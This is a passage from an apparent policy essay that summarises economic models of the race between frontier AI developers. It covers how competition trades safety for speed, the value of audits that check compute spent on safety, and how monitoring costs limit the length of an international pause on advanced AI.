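More competition can increase safety spending in Tsoy's model, because a provider with more business customers earns more from the same safety training. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the opposite effect for competition between the developers themselves. In its model, firms divide limited resources between safety and speed, and more speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build AI that matches people across most tasks. As more firms join, each puts a larger share into speed, and the race ends sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

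When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect success to do more harm than good. Suppose, as an invented example, that the winner gains $100 billion if all goes well, a disaster costs every firm $200 billion whoever causes it, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. The winner can then expect to lose $20 billion on average, but a firm that drops out while a rival wins can expect to lose $80 billion, so it stays in. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms race "because other firms are racing". This also helps explain why executives who invest billions in AI ask for rules that would bind all of them.

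Giving firms more to spend always speeds up the race. It also makes disaster less likely when there are fewer firms than the same critical number, because some of the money goes to safety, but more likely when there are more. An audit that takes up the time of a company's own researchers resembles a cut in its resources. In an industry with only a few leading developers, such a cut could make disaster more likely unless the audit prevents more harm than the researchers would have. This is a reason for someone else to pay for audits where possible, though outside money can't replace the staff who know how a company's systems work.

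Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extends the single-laboratory model to three competitors. Each wants the commercial prize for arriving first and counts only its own share of the damage from going faster. In the model, they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set to maximise their combined payoff, would extend the time to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. Making every laboratory spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety while the race continues would cut the risk only to 53.6 percent.

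These numbers don't show that competition causes today's pace, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would put half of their computing power into research. That choice builds the 18-month race into the model. The 69-month figure also leaves out foreign rivals and what customers lose by waiting. A rival that could catch up in a year would overtake companies that took an extra four years.

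In the model, the audits promised in the White House accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster. The audits could reduce risk by improving safety work. The earlier argument that audits let rivals trust each other enough to wait applies only if the rivals have promised to wait, and the accord doesn't contain that promise.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a company that can convincingly commit to a slower, safer path should lead its competitors to slow down as well. Gan finds that rivals slow only part of the way, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every company. In both cases, auditors would help most by checking that companies keep to a limit on development speed, and Gan's results suggest that they would need to check every leading company.

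### Checking that a company keeps to the split

Gan's single-laboratory model assumes that the regulator can see how the company uses its chips and can enforce the shares it sets. Regulators can do neither today, and an audit would mainly supply the missing information. Auditors would have to check how much computing power went to each of the three uses and whether the safety work also advanced capability.

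The model can give a rough value for this check. Suppose a company has promised the constant 14.8 percent of its computing power to safety but, without an audit, there is a 30 percent chance that it will quietly return to 5 percent. That lapse would raise the risk of catastrophe from 57.7 to 75 percent. If auditors would discover and reverse half of such lapses in time, the audit lowers the risk by 2.6 percentage points on average. Moving one more point of computing power from customers to safety at the 14.8 percent allocation lowers the risk by about 1.4 points, so the audit reduces risk as much as moving almost two points would. For Anthropic, at its third-quarter 2026 rate of spending, that much computing power would cost roughly $750 million a year.

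The 30 percent and the one half are invented, and the answer changes in proportion to them. If the chance of a lapse were only 1 percent, the audit would be worth about $25 million. That is still more than published guesses of what even the most thorough audits cost, not counting the company's staff time.

The audit would also have to come early. In the schedule with one change, safety gets about a quarter of computing power for 12 months and 5 percent after that. If the auditor waited until the end of the first year to check whether the company had kept its promise, the extra safety work would already be due to stop. Monthly records of chip use, with occasional surprise checks, would suit this schedule better than a yearly report.

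Unlike the other models, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes the cost of verification. In its model, two countries agree to pause their most advanced AI, and each pays to monitor the other. The agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause.

Monitoring becomes more expensive over time because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly broke the pause. After two years it would need less than six months, so inspectors would have to be more certain of catching it quickly. In Gan's example, the agreement can last almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If each country also does extra safety research that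 the other can verify, the agreement can last about 25 months at the original monitoring cost.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, far longer than any of these. The modeled lengths depend on assumed costs and payoffs, and Gan leaves out the military secrets a country might reveal by admitting inspectors. But they give funders a reason to pay for cheaper inspection methods now, since in this example halving the price of monitoring lengthens the pause more than the extra safety research does.
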